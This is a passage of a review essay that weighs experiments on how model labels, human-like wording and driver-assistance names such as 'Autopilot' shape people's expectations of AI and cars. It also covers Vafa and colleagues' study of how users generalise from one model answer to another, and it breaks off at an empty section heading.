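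For a third of participants, the "oversold" group, the page named a better model than the one they used. For example, someone might read about GPT-5 but use GPT-3.5. Another third were "undersold", with a page that named a worse model, and the rest read an accurate page. Before using the model, the oversold group rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, the accurate group at 5.33 and the undersold group at 4.79. The gap between the oversold and undersold groups was 0.66 standard deviations. On a five-point scale of expected usefulness and ease of use, these groups averaged 4.21 and 3.96, a gap of 0.43 standard deviations.

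These figures understate the effect of the label, because the oversold and undersold groups both included people who saw the middle model's page. Let *t*, *m* and *b* be the average intelligence ratings that people give after reading about the top, middle and bottom models. Two-thirds of the oversold group read about the top model and one-third about the middle one, so their average should be (2*t* + *m*)/3. The undersold average should be (2*b* + *m*)/3. The difference is

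(2/3) × (*t* − *b*) = 5.46 − 4.79 = 0.67,

which makes *t* − *b* about 1. Reading about the top model instead of the bottom one therefore raised the rating by roughly a full point.

Nobody had used a model yet, and each of the three pages was equally common in the accurate group, so that group's average rating should lie halfway between those of the undersold and oversold groups, at about 5.1. The observed average was 5.33, which is close enough for chance to explain the difference. The undersold group rated its models well below the accurate group, while the oversold group was barely above it, but this isn't good evidence that a modest description affects people more than a boastful one.

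The paper is inconsistent about whether the first survey came before or after the web page. Its description of the procedure places the survey first, which would mean the page could not have affected the first ratings, but the rest of the paper describes those ratings as reactions to the page. Randomly assigned groups would differ this much by chance only about once in a thousand times, so the survey very probably came after the page.

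Participants then worked with the model on three tasks for at least five minutes each. They recreated a target picture, wrote to an employer about a sales job, and turned sets of letters into funny acronyms. Afterwards, the oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised them. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap between the groups narrowed but did not close, though they report no significance test for the remaining gap. If it did remain, it is more striking because the oversold participants had used weaker models on average.

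The label did not reliably affect the quality of what people produced. Quality rose by 0.44 standard deviations with each step up in the actual model. With each step up in the label, it rose by 0.14, which chance could easily explain.

Morabito and colleagues also found that, on the acronym task, oversold participants sent more and shorter messages, mostly commands such as "try again", while undersold participants more often built on the model's suggestions. The label may not fully explain this difference, because the undersold group had better models on average, and someone who gets poor acronyms has good reason to keep asking for new ones.

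### What this means for ratings and leaderboards

Participants' opinions of the model improved if it had met their expectations and if they felt more confident working with it. These two factors had coefficients between 0.36 and 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. The quality of the finished work had coefficients of −0.01 for opinions of the model's usefulness and 0.11 for opinions of its intelligence, and neither differed reliably from zero. Morabito and colleagues conclude that users' evaluations measure "expectation management at least as much as the model itself".

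The finding about quality is less secure than the finding about expectations. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. Imprecise scores make a real relationship look weaker. For example, if the scores correlated at 0.5 with true quality, a true correlation of 0.2 between quality and opinion would appear as 0.1. Users may have noticed the quality of the work more than these results suggest.

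The experiment applies most directly to ratings from people who know which model they are using, as in a customer survey or the feedback buttons inside a product. Morabito and colleagues based the reasoning and creativity scores on their web page on the rankings of LMArena, a public leaderboard. If a high rank raises people's expectations of a model, and high expectations make them rate it more generously, the rank can help to produce ratings that seem to confirm it.

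LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, guards against this by showing users two answers to the same question and hiding which models wrote them until the user has voted. Morabito and colleagues name its data as a concern, but their participants each rated a single model whose supposed identity they knew, so the results do not show that reputation affects blind votes. The researchers point out that hiding the name helps only if people cannot work it out from the answer, so reputation could still affect votes if users recognise a model by its style.

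Survey results also depend on the question. Asking "How intelligent is this model?" may favour an oversold product, since some of its initial advantage seems to remain after people use it, while asking whether the model met expectations may favour a modestly described one. After the acronym task, undersold participants gave an average of 2.37 on a three-point scale from "fell short" to "exceeded", and oversold participants gave 2.06, though part of the difference is probably due to the undersold group's better models. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity or measuring people's expectations before they use it.

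### Why the results differ

The experiments look more consistent if one separates a description's wording from its claims about the system. Inie and colleagues changed the wording of each pitch but tried to keep the product's functions the same, and the average effect on trust was tiny. Hou and colleagues did the same with whole articles. By contrast, people who watched the companion video heard that language models show empathy and understand their users, and the web page included a name and a reasoning score for its model. Expressing each effect as a share of its scale's range allows a rough comparison.

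| Change in the description | What people rated | Difference | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like instead of plain wording in articles about language models | Whether AI is good for society | 0.00 | 0% |
| Articles about danger (before and after reading) | Whether AI is good for society | 0.40 | 10% |
| Companion video instead of another video or none | Cognitive capacities of language models | 0.53 | 9% |
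| A page that oversold the model instead of underselling it | The model's intelligence | 0.67 | 11% |

The first two rows provide the cleanest comparison because they come from the same experiment and the same question, while the other rows come from different experiments with different questions. Even so, the question was about harm to society, which the articles about danger discussed, and the change of verbs had no obvious bearing on it. Mental verbs might have had more effect if Hou and colleagues had asked about mental capacities.

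The companion video changed the verbs, the claims and the picture of the model at once, so the experiment cannot show which of them raised the ratings. To find out, the researchers would need one video that makes the same claims in plain language and another that uses words such as "understands" without the promise of friendship. The web page showed a model's name together with its scores, so that experiment cannot separate the effect of a famous name from that of the scores.

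There is good reason to expect claims about what a system has done to matter more than the verbs used to describe it. Both versions of the language-model articles reported that OpenAI's o1 model solved 83% of the problems in a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad, while earlier models solved 13%. Both also compared its answers in physics, chemistry and biology with those of PhD students. Someone who learns this has strong evidence of ability and can draw generous conclusions whether the article says the model "thinks" or "processes". If people infer abilities mainly from what a system has done, removing the mental verbs should change very little.

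The plain articles also contained capability terms, such as "complex reasoning tasks" and "enhanced reasoning functions", because the researchers changed the verb more consistently than the noun. The experiment therefore compared more and less human-like language, and readers of the plain version could still conclude that the model reasons.

### One exposure, and readers who already know AI

All of these experiments tested the effect of brief exposure to a description. Critics of using mental words for machines may be more concerned about people reading for years that machines "learn" and "understand". Hou and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exposure could have a larger effect, and that even a small effect could matter across a very large population.

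Repeated exposure to human-like descriptions of AI is hard to study because no ordinary group of adults has avoided them. The people who read the plain articles in 2026 had presumably seen many such descriptions before, so the experiment could measure only the effect of reading a few more pages of them. If years of news stories had already shaped everyone's expectations, the two groups would give similar answers even though the wording had mattered a great deal in the past.

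Experience with the technology could also weaken the effect of a description. Among the participants in Hou and colleagues' study, 89% had used a chatbot and 41% interacted with AI frequently or very frequently. People with this experience can judge a language model by what it has done for them. A similar prediction follows from the model of human projection.

The evidence is mixed on whether experience with an AI system weakens the effect of how it is described. Viewers of the companion video who had worked through the eight questions with Theta rated the cognitive capacities of systems like it at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who had not yet done so. Direct experience had apparently reduced the video's effect, but Theta was designed to be wrong half the time, which made it unusually discouraging to work with. In Morabito and colleagues' experiment, the web page affected frequent chatbot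 users about as much as others, though a sample of 162 could easily miss a moderate difference.

General familiarity with chatbots may not help people much when they first use a particular model. A frequent user knows what her usual chatbot can do, but if a web page tells her that she is using the newest version or an old one, she has no experience of that model to check the label against. That may be why such labels can still affect people who would ignore a change of verb.

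### Expectations about other abilities

Hou and colleagues measured opinions on responsibility, control, jobs, safety and AI's effect on society. They did not ask whether readers expected abilities that nobody had shown them, which is the critics' central worry about words such as "reasons". The closest questions were whether AI systems will be as good as doctors or teachers in 10 to 20 years, and the answers depend on what people think about future technology as well as what they believe about the model in the article. A reader could become convinced that today's models can check a contract for mistakes and still give the same answers as before.

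Inie and colleagues warn that people may see a system handle data well and assume it is equally good at complex decisions or ethical judgements. But their experiment measured trust, and someone can trust a product to do its advertised job without expecting it to do anything else. These experiments have barely tested whether mental words lead people to expect a wider range of abilities.

A fairly simple direct test would have two groups read the same report of a model's results in mathematics, except that in one version the model "reasons through" the problems and in the other it "produces answers to" them. Neither version would use the noun "reasoning". Both groups would then forecast how many questions out of 100 the model would get right in subjects the report doesn't mention, such as contract law or planning a journey. A third group could read the "produces answers to" version with a lower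 mathematics score, so that researchers could compare the effect of the wording with the effect of a change in the model's performance.

The experiment would need a large sample if the word has only a small effect. With the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number of people in each group is about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s*/*d*)²,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the forecasts and *d* is the difference that the researchers want to detect. If forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 392 people per group. Hou and colleagues had 337 readers of the language-model articles across both versions. That would be enough to detect a difference of 10 points, which needs only 98 people per group, but they would probably miss one of 5.

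## The names of driver-assistance systems

The experiments on descriptions of language models barely asked people which specific abilities they expected. Road-safety researchers have asked drivers such questions, because the names of some driver-assistance systems suggest that the car can drive itself, and a driver who believes this may crash. "Autopilot" doesn't name a mental ability, so it isn't a capability term, but it also leaves people to infer what else the machine can do.

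### What the car does and what the driver must do

*New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*, a 2019 article by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), explains that engineers sort driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the driver does everything, and at Level 5 the car drives itself under all conditions. A Level 1 system either steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane or holds a set speed and slows down to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. A Level 2 system, called partial automation, does both at once, but the driver must still watch the road the whole time and be ready to brake or steer at any moment.

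On a clear motorway, a Level 2 car does nearly everything a passenger would see a human driver do, but its radar can lose a vehicle that goes over the crest of a hill, and its cameras can lose the lane when the markings fade. It is natural to expect the car to brake for someone standing in the road, because a person who can hold a lane and keep a safe distance for an hour will also do that.

Drivers may not learn these limits from the car itself. IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from behind the wheel of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz and asked what its driver-assistance system was doing. Almost everyone could tell when the car had adjusted its speed or detected a vehicle ahead. Most struggled to understand what was happening when a vehicle ahead was still out of range, even if they had been given a short lesson on the dashboard symbols. The lesson helped many people notice when the car had stopped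 steering, but they often couldn't explain why.

### Five names and no other information

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) describes a telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers that IIHS ran in October and November 2018. Interviewers gave each driver the names of two systems, chosen at random from five Level 2 systems then on sale, and asked which behaviours would be safe while each was on. They didn't mention the manufacturers or explain what the systems did.

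In a survey reported in *Study* (Sumagaysay, 2019), 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Tesla's "Autopilot". The figure was 33% for Nissan's "ProPilot Assist", 27% for both BMW's "Driving Assistant Plus" and Cadillac's "Super Cruise", and 21% for "Traffic Jam Assist", which Audi and Acura used. Respondents were also more likely to consider every other behaviour in the survey safe with "Autopilot" than with the other systems, including looking at the scenery, reading a book, texting and talking on a mobile phone. Six per cent thought a nap would be fine with "Autopilot", compared with 3% for the other systems.

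About 800 people answered questions about each name (2,005 × 2/5). If their answers are treated as a simple random sample, the 15-point gap between "Autopilot" and "ProPilot Assist" has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Because no group heard about a system without a name, the survey can't show whether "Autopilot" raised people's expectations or the other names lowered them.

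The names could also lead people to expect too little. Cadillac designed Super Cruise to let drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, as long as they kept their eyes on the road. It was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers to put their hands back, yet only about a quarter of the people who heard its name thought hands-off driving would be safe. Far more people thought it would be safe with Autopilot, which required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

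### Tesla's reply, and what owners think

Tesla objected that the survey did not represent the views of Tesla owners or anyone who had used Autopilot. A spokeswoman said that Tesla gives owners clear guidance before and during use, and that if IIHS opposed the name "Autopilot", it presumably opposed "automobile" too. IIHS answered that it had wanted to know how the general public understands the names. Few respondents had driven a car with a Level 2 system, so Tesla was right that the results are weak evidence of what its customers think.

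In 2016 the German transport authority asked Tesla to stop using the name Autopilot, and Tesla commissioned a survey of 675 owners in Germany. Korosec (2016) reports in *Tesla to Germany* that 98% said they understood that the driver is expected to keep control of the car at all times. But the question was about what the driver is supposed to do, and an owner can know that rule and still think the car would manage without her.

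A later IIHS survey covered about 600 regular users of three systems, roughly 200 for each. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports how many were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, although none of the cars were.

| System | Heard only the name, and thought hands-off driving safe | Regular users comfortable treating the car as self-driving |
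|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 48% | 42% |
| ProPilot Assist | 33% | 12% |
| Super Cruise | 27% | 53% |

Some Tesla owners evidently still make the mistake that worried IIHS. But the name can't be the main reason the groups of owners differed. Super Cruise's name had made a modest impression on the public, yet the system had the most users who were comfortable treating it as self-driving. IIHS suggests that design and marketing contributed. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, and its television advertisements showed drivers clapping along to a song. An owner who has driven hands-free for hundreds of miles has seen the car do something impressive, and may infer wider abilities from that, whatever the system is called.

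The owners also differed in age. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. Cautious drivers may also have chosen different cars from the start. And some people are comfortable with risks they understand, so being "comfortable" treating a car as self-driving is not quite the same as believing it can drive itself.

It is also hard to tell from a crash whether a system's name misled the driver. In March 2019 a Tesla driver died in Florida when his car drove under a lorry's trailer. Autopilot was on, and the car had not detected his hands on the wheel. This shows that he was relying on the system, but not what he believed about it or whether its name influenced that belief. After another driver died in 2016, his family said he had known that his car was not autonomous.

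### AutonoDrive and DriveAssist

Researchers have to assign information at random to find out whether it changes what drivers believe and do. AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) describes an experiment with 90 drivers from the Washington area, none of whom had driven a Level 2 car. All of them received a short training session on the same system, which was really Super Cruise. For half of them, the researchers called it "AutonoDrive" and emphasised its capabilities and convenience. For the other half, they called it "DriveAssist" and emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both versions were accurate and included the important safety information.

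The AutonoDrive group was significantly more likely to believe that the car could detect and respond to hazards such as a construction worker standing in the road or a vehicle alongside drifting into its lane, even though both groups had read training materials explicitly stating that it couldn't. The group's belief in specific abilities that they had just read the car lacked is stronger evidence of a generous inference than a rise in general ratings of intelligence or trust. They were also more willing to take risks at the wheel, such as talking on a phone.

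Participants then drove a Cadillac with the system for about 31 miles on a motorway, with a researcher in the passenger seat. The AutonoDrive group spent more time with their hands away from the wheel and feet away from the pedals. Since Super Cruise permits hands-free driving, this alone doesn't show misuse. More worryingly, the group was also more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond when the system switched off unexpectedly, and a car at 60 miles an hour covers 440 feet in five seconds.

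Many of the differences in belief remained after the drive, and some grew. This is understandable, because a motorway trip on which the car steers well shows drivers more of the performance that impressed them but gives them little chance to check the abilities they inferred from it, such as how the car would respond to a construction worker.

The experiment cannot show how much the name contributed, because the researchers changed the name and the training together. The training's emphasis on convenience might have produced the same results if they had called the system "DriveAssist" throughout. They could have separated the two effects by giving half of each training group the other name. This would not have required more drivers, because each comparison would still have been between two groups of 45. With groups of that size, a difference had to be fairly large, about 0.6 standard deviations,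 for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of the name.

### California's case against Tesla

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers in the state, accused Tesla in November 2023 of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to a sentence on Tesla's website about trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found against Tesla and proposed suspending its licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV announced in December that it had adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla would keep its manufacturing licence, and would lose its dealer licence for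 30 days only if it failed to address its use of the name "Autopilot" within 60 days.

Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, having already renamed its other system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026, the California DMV confirmed that it would not suspend Tesla (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla still asked a Los Angeles court to throw out the DMV's order, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled the company a false advertiser (Konnath, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*, 2026).

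Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* reports that the judge considered surveys of how people understood Tesla's marketing. The judge found the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", but did not find "Autopilot" unambiguously false. Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take "Full Self-Driving" literally. It had also long said that "Autopilot" refers to the systems in aeroplanes, which still need a pilot, but the judge found that a reasonable person could believe that a car on Autopilot doesn't need the driver's constant, undivided attention.

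People disagree about the name "Autopilot" partly because they know different things about aircraft. A pilot may think of a system that holds a course while she monitors it. Someone who has only seen autopilots in films may think of a plane that flies itself, and so expect too much of the car.

Tesla disputes in its court filing that anyone was misled. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) quotes its argument that nobody could buy or use either feature without seeing repeated statements that it did not make the car autonomous. Tesla also complained that the department had called no consumers as witnesses and had relied almost entirely on one law professor. However, Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* states that a poll Tesla presented found about a third of buyers at least partly confused by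 the names. Electrek is openly hostile to Tesla's marketing, but the figure came from the company's own expert, so it is hard to dismiss as the product of a biased survey.

The decision is better evidence about whether the names could produce false beliefs than about how many people held them. A 2022 California law, described in Trellis' *California DMV Seeks Suspension of Tesla's Licenses Over Self-Driving Claims*, forbids names that would lead a reasonable person to think a car drives itself. A judge can apply that standard without estimating the share of buyers who thought so. The decision also concerned the website's claims, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a name any better than the AAA Foundation experiment does.

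In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that customers suing Tesla could not proceed as a group. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, the reason was that nothing proved they had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. In the telephone survey, by contrast, the researchers knew exactly what each person had heard.

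### Why a name may matter more for a car

Changing a driver-assistance system's name changed drivers' answers by as much as 27 percentage points, while human-like wording made little or no detectable difference in most comparisons of descriptions of AI. The most obvious reason is that the drivers, who were interviewed by telephone, were given only the name and had to answer from whatever it brought to mind, as Dreyfuss and Raux's account of projection would suggest. People who read whole articles about language models had far more information.

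The questions were also much more directly related to the information people were given. Whether one can safely let go of the wheel depends on what the car can do, and "Autopilot" and "Traffic Jam Assist" suggest different answers. The second name also includes the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Replacing a mental verb with a plain one in an article gives readers no such clue.

A buyer at a dealership has more information than the survey's respondents did, so the name probably matters less to her than the 48% figure suggests. Teoh found that drivers would consult various sources to learn how to use such a system, and regarded the name as only one piece of information. But she can't easily check what the name has led her to expect, because she has no safe way to find out on the road whether her car would stop for a construction worker. A chatbot's arithmetic is easier to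 check, since a user can give it a sum she has already worked out.

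## Experiments on inferring one answer from another

A user who has checked a chatbot's answer to one sum still has to decide which other questions to trust it with. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make that decision by showing them how a language model had answered one question, then asking how likely the model was to answer another correctly.

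The rule that people follow in doing this is the human generalisation function, written

*b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*).

This is the probability that a person gives to model *f* answering question *x* correctly, once she has seen its answer to question *x*′. If *b*(*x* | *f*) is the probability she gave beforehand, her change of belief is

Δ = *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*) − *b*(*x* | *f*).

The function describes how people use the evidence, whether or not they are right to do so. The same habit of generalising could work well with one model and badly with another.

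### When users choose the questions

A benchmark score is an average over questions that somebody fixed in advance. Let *t*(*x*, *f*) be 1 if the model answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let *p*(*x*) be that question's share of the test. The score is then

benchmark performance = Σ *p*(*x*) × *t*(*x*, *f*).

People who use a chatbot pick their own questions, and their choice depends partly on what they think the model can do. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace *p*(*x*) with *h*(*x* | *f*), the share of question *x* among those that people choose to give to model *f*:

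performance under human deployment = Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) × *t*(*x*, *f*).

Their example has two models that never make a mistake in arithmetic. The first can do nothing else. The second can also answer every question about multivariable calculus, but none about single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. On a benchmark divided equally among the three subjects, the first model would score 1/3 and the second 2/3.

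Now suppose that a user correctly works out that the first model can only do arithmetic, and uses it for nothing else. She decides that the second can do any mathematics, and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question. Under human deployment, the scores are

first model: 1 × 1 = 1

second model: (1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0) = 2/3.

The second model knows more but has the worse record, because the user trusted it with questions it couldn't answer. Her inference would have been sound if she had been judging a person. *Using the Nested Structure of Knowledge to Infer What Others Know* proposes that people who know rare things usually know the common ones too, and finds that 848 American adults could judge from very little information how knowledgeable others were. Real machines can break this pattern. Language models had already won medals in international mathematics competitions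 when *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examined the mistakes such models make in simple addition.

A model with a perfect record is not always more useful, though. If the user has 100 questions of each kind, the first model gives her 100 right answers and leaves the other 200 questions to her. The second gives her 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a right answer is worth 1 to her and a wrong one does her *c* of harm, the first model is worth 100 and the second 200 − 100*c*. The second is more useful to her if a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good.

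Vafa and colleagues also prove that such reversals are possible for almost any two models. Suppose that the better model can answer everything the weaker one can, but still gets at least one question wrong, and that the weaker one gets at least one right. Someone who asks the better model only a question it gets wrong, and the weaker model only a question it gets right, will score the better model 0 and the weaker one 1. No sensible user would choose questions this way, so the proof doesn't show how often reversals happen, which depends on how people generalise.

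### The survey

Vafa and colleagues recruited participants online and gave each 15 pairs of questions. For each pair, participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw how a language model had responded to the other question and could revise their estimate. The researchers never named a model, so participants had to rely on their general impression of language models.

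The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks. Of these, 57 were from MMLU and covered academic and practical subjects from literature to law. The other 22 were from BIG-Bench Hard, whose makers chose tasks that were difficult for language models.

In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs, most answers did not change anyone's estimate. To collect fewer unchanged estimates, the researchers ran the main survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and drew most of the next stage's pairs from its top-ranked tenth. They ended with 18,480 judgments, plus a test set of 492 pairs, each judged by at least eight people. The usual total of 18,972 adds the two, counting each test pair once.

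Because the researchers went looking for pairs that would change beliefs, the full data set overstates how often people generalise.

### Which answers changed people's minds

About two-thirds of the test set, or 328 pairs, came from the 1% that BERT rated most likely to change beliefs, and the rest came from the 1% it rated least likely. For 43% of the test pairs, or about 212, a majority of the people who judged the pair changed their beliefs. Even if all of these came from the group rated most likely, more than a third of the pairs in that group did not change most people's beliefs.

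The changes followed a pattern that a computer could learn. Vafa and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a prediction method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair that changed beliefs than to a randomly chosen pair that didn't. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction would give 1.

| What the method used | AUC |
|---|---|
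| Whether the first answer was right | 0.60 |
| The same, plus whether both questions came from the same task | 0.69 |
| The text of both questions, and whether the first answer was right (BERT) | 0.81 |

People evidently paid attention to what the questions were about. However, the test pairs were ones BERT had already ranked near the top or the bottom, which are easier to tell apart than ordinary pairs. BERT would therefore probably score lower than 0.81 on pairs chosen at random.

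Wrong answers seemed to affect people's beliefs more than right ones. For each of 10,000 random pairs of questions, Vafa and colleagues had BERT predict how likely people were to change their beliefs if a model answered the first question correctly, and how likely if it answered incorrectly. The average predicted probability was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. These figures are BERT's predictions, but the survey responses showed the same tendency.

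This asymmetry needn't be unfair to the machine. Consider someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that a model will answer the first question correctly. If she is consistent, she can't expect her opinion about the second question to rise on average before she has seen any evidence. The possible rise and the possible fall have to balance:

0.7 × rise after a right answer = 0.3 × fall after a wrong answer.

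Her confidence must fall 2.3 times as much after a mistake as it rises after a correct answer, for example by 7 points rather than 3. If she reports her beliefs in round numbers, she may report the fall but not the rise. Anyone who starts out fairly confident in language models should therefore react more to their mistakes.

*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which people generalised more broadly from an AI system's error than from a comparable human error, extending their doubts to other AI systems. They did so apparently because they thought AI was less flexible and less able to learn from its mistakes. One chatbot's mistake could therefore make people underrate another chatbot that would not have made it.

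Question difficulty also mattered, as the ability model predicts. BERT predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would not change people's confidence about a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer would lower it. One participant explained a change of mind by writing that the model "had a problem with an easy question".

### GPT-4 and the cautious user

Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations with the actual answers of eight language models. Let *y* be 1 if a model answers the second question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let *b* be the estimated belief that it will. The score for one pair is

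*y* × *b* + *α* × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*).

A model scores well if people are confident about the questions it gets right and doubtful about those it gets wrong. The weight *α* sets how much wrong answers count. Someone who loses *α* times as much from a wrong answer as she gains from a right one should use the model only if her confidence is at least *α*/(1 + *α*). This threshold is 50% when *α* is 1 and 99% when *α* is 99. The researchers added up the scores and divided by the highest possible total, so a perfect match scores 1.

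| Confidence threshold | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.528 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best at the 50% and 90% thresholds and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. In MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), Rambachan said that improving models "can almost trick people" into expecting good answers to related questions.

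The evidence for this reversal is weak. At the 99% threshold, all eight scores lie between 0.379 and 0.392, and GPT-4 came last by only 0.002. The scores come from 500 randomly sampled pairs, and the paper gives no margins of error. If GPT-4 got 150 of the questions wrong, and the estimated beliefs about those questions had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard error of its score would be about 0.10/√150, or 0.008. Chance could therefore plausibly explain much of the gap.

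A second scoring rule, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, also ranked GPT-4 last at 99%, with a clearer gap between it and the best model. But it still ranked GPT-4 first at 95%, so both rules support the reversal only for extremely cautious users.

It is also easy to misread what the score measures at that threshold. When a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, the score is nearly equal to

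1 − average belief about the questions the model got wrong.

GPT-4's 0.379 thus corresponds to an average confidence of about 62% on the questions it got wrong, and Alpaca's 0.392 to about 61%. The difference between the models is tiny, but the estimated confidence was strikingly high for every model, given that each average covers only the questions that model got wrong.

Dividing by the highest possible total also removes any credit for making fewer mistakes. Suppose a strong model gets 20 questions in 100 wrong and a weak one gets 60 wrong. Someone who used both models for every question would get three times as many wrong answers from the weak one, yet the two could have the same score at a 99% threshold. The formula also doesn't account for whether anyone's confidence reaches the threshold. A user who requires 99% confidence would not use either model for a question on which she was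 62% confident.

The beliefs in these calculations were also estimates, which the researchers made by combining BERT's predicted chance of a change with the average beliefs participants reported after right and wrong answers. A model could affect these estimates only by getting the first question right or wrong, so a more accurate model would usually raise confidence on all questions, including those it would fail. This alone could put a strong model slightly behind at 99%. Real users also see a model's explanations and know its reputation, either of which could make them more or less confident than BERT predicted.

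All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with current ones. Better models may mislead cautious users, but these scores are weak evidence that they do.

The survey also found clearer individual cases of misplaced confidence. Participants became more confident that a model could evaluate a string of additions and multiplications after seeing it calculate a quantity in economics. Llama-2 (70B) answered the economics question correctly but got the arithmetic wrong. It also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy correctly but failed to identify which of two actions was clearly wrong. Researchers have since tested directly whether models can apply the concepts they define.

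### Predicting people and predicting machines

If people generalise about machines as they do about each other, inferring one answer from another should work better when the answers come from a person. Vafa and colleagues tested this on a small scale with school chemistry questions and simple logic puzzles, using human answers from fifteen people. Participants who judged the answers knew that each came from either a person or an AI system, but not which.

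Participants' confidence predicted whether a person would answer correctly better than it predicted whether a language model would. People were more likely than the models to be right when participants expected a correct answer, and more likely to be wrong when participants expected a mistake. Participants didn't know whose answers they were judging, so a special attitude towards machines can't explain the difference.

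MIT described this result more boldly, saying that participants did "quite well" at generalising about people and "much worse" about language models. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises it similarly. Neither mentions that the comparison is based on 585 pairs of questions from two tasks. Vafa and colleagues limited their conclusion to these questions, models and participants, and called for a broader study.

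### From one success to general ability

In the survey, people seem to generalise selectively, to questions they think are related, rather than inferring general ability from one success. BERT predicted that a right answer about a television comedy would hardly ever make people more confident about arithmetic. Brooks's examples are compatible with this, since knowing the shape of a Frisbee is closely related to recognising a game of Frisbee.

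However, Δ doesn't capture overestimates that people already held, because it is zero for any unchanged belief, whether accurate or much too high. Someone may have concluded before the survey, from news stories or from using a chatbot, that language models can answer almost anything, which leaves little room for her estimate to rise. The estimated confidence of over 60% on questions that the models got wrong suggests that such overestimates were common.

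One answer is also weak evidence. Even an observer who assumes that a machine has a single level of ability should raise her forecast only a few points after an easy success, and she may not bother to report so small a change. But many such changes could add up over a long conversation. Vafa and colleagues collected judgments based on only one previous answer and left testing how people combine several answers to later work.

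The closest follow-up, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), gave people much more evidence. In it, 240 American adults worked with one simulated assistant on three tasks in random order. The assistant's scripted answers were right 30% of the time in checking grammar, 60% in planning trips and 90% in answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task and saw the correct answer after every round.

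Participants who rated the assistant's accuracy higher at the end of one task also rated it higher at the start of the next, by about 3 points for every extra 10. Biswas and colleagues take this as evidence that people form a global impression of an AI system rather than judging it afresh on each task.

Part of this link probably reflects differences between people. An optimist will give high estimates for every task, even if nothing she learns from one affects her estimate for the next. When Biswas and colleagues compared each participant only with herself, an estimate 10 points higher on one task was followed by an estimate just 0.4 points higher on the next, a difference that chance could easily explain. This method tends to understate carry-over when each person changes task only twice, so the true effect may be larger.

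The assistant's actual accuracy offers a better test, because the tasks came in random order, regardless of how optimistic each person was. Each extra point of accuracy in one task raised the opening estimate for the next by 0.088 points. People who had just done the task with 90% accuracy therefore started about 5 points higher (60 × 0.088) than those who had just done the one with 30%. Each task always had the same accuracy level, so some of this difference could be due to the tasks themselves. Either way, ten rounds of very good or very bad performance made only a modest difference to what people expected next.

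Participants were also cautious within each task, changing their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. This would limit any carry-over, because they began the second task without having fully adjusted to the evidence from the first. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between unrelated tasks as the rational response. But a user can't be sure in advance that one system's abilities are unrelated, so a small carry-over may be sensible.

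The experiment also supports an assumption behind performance under human deployment, that people use a system where they believe it will do well. Participants were more likely to let the assistant answer if they thought it was accurate, and less likely if they felt confident that they could answer themselves.

### Teaching people where a model fails

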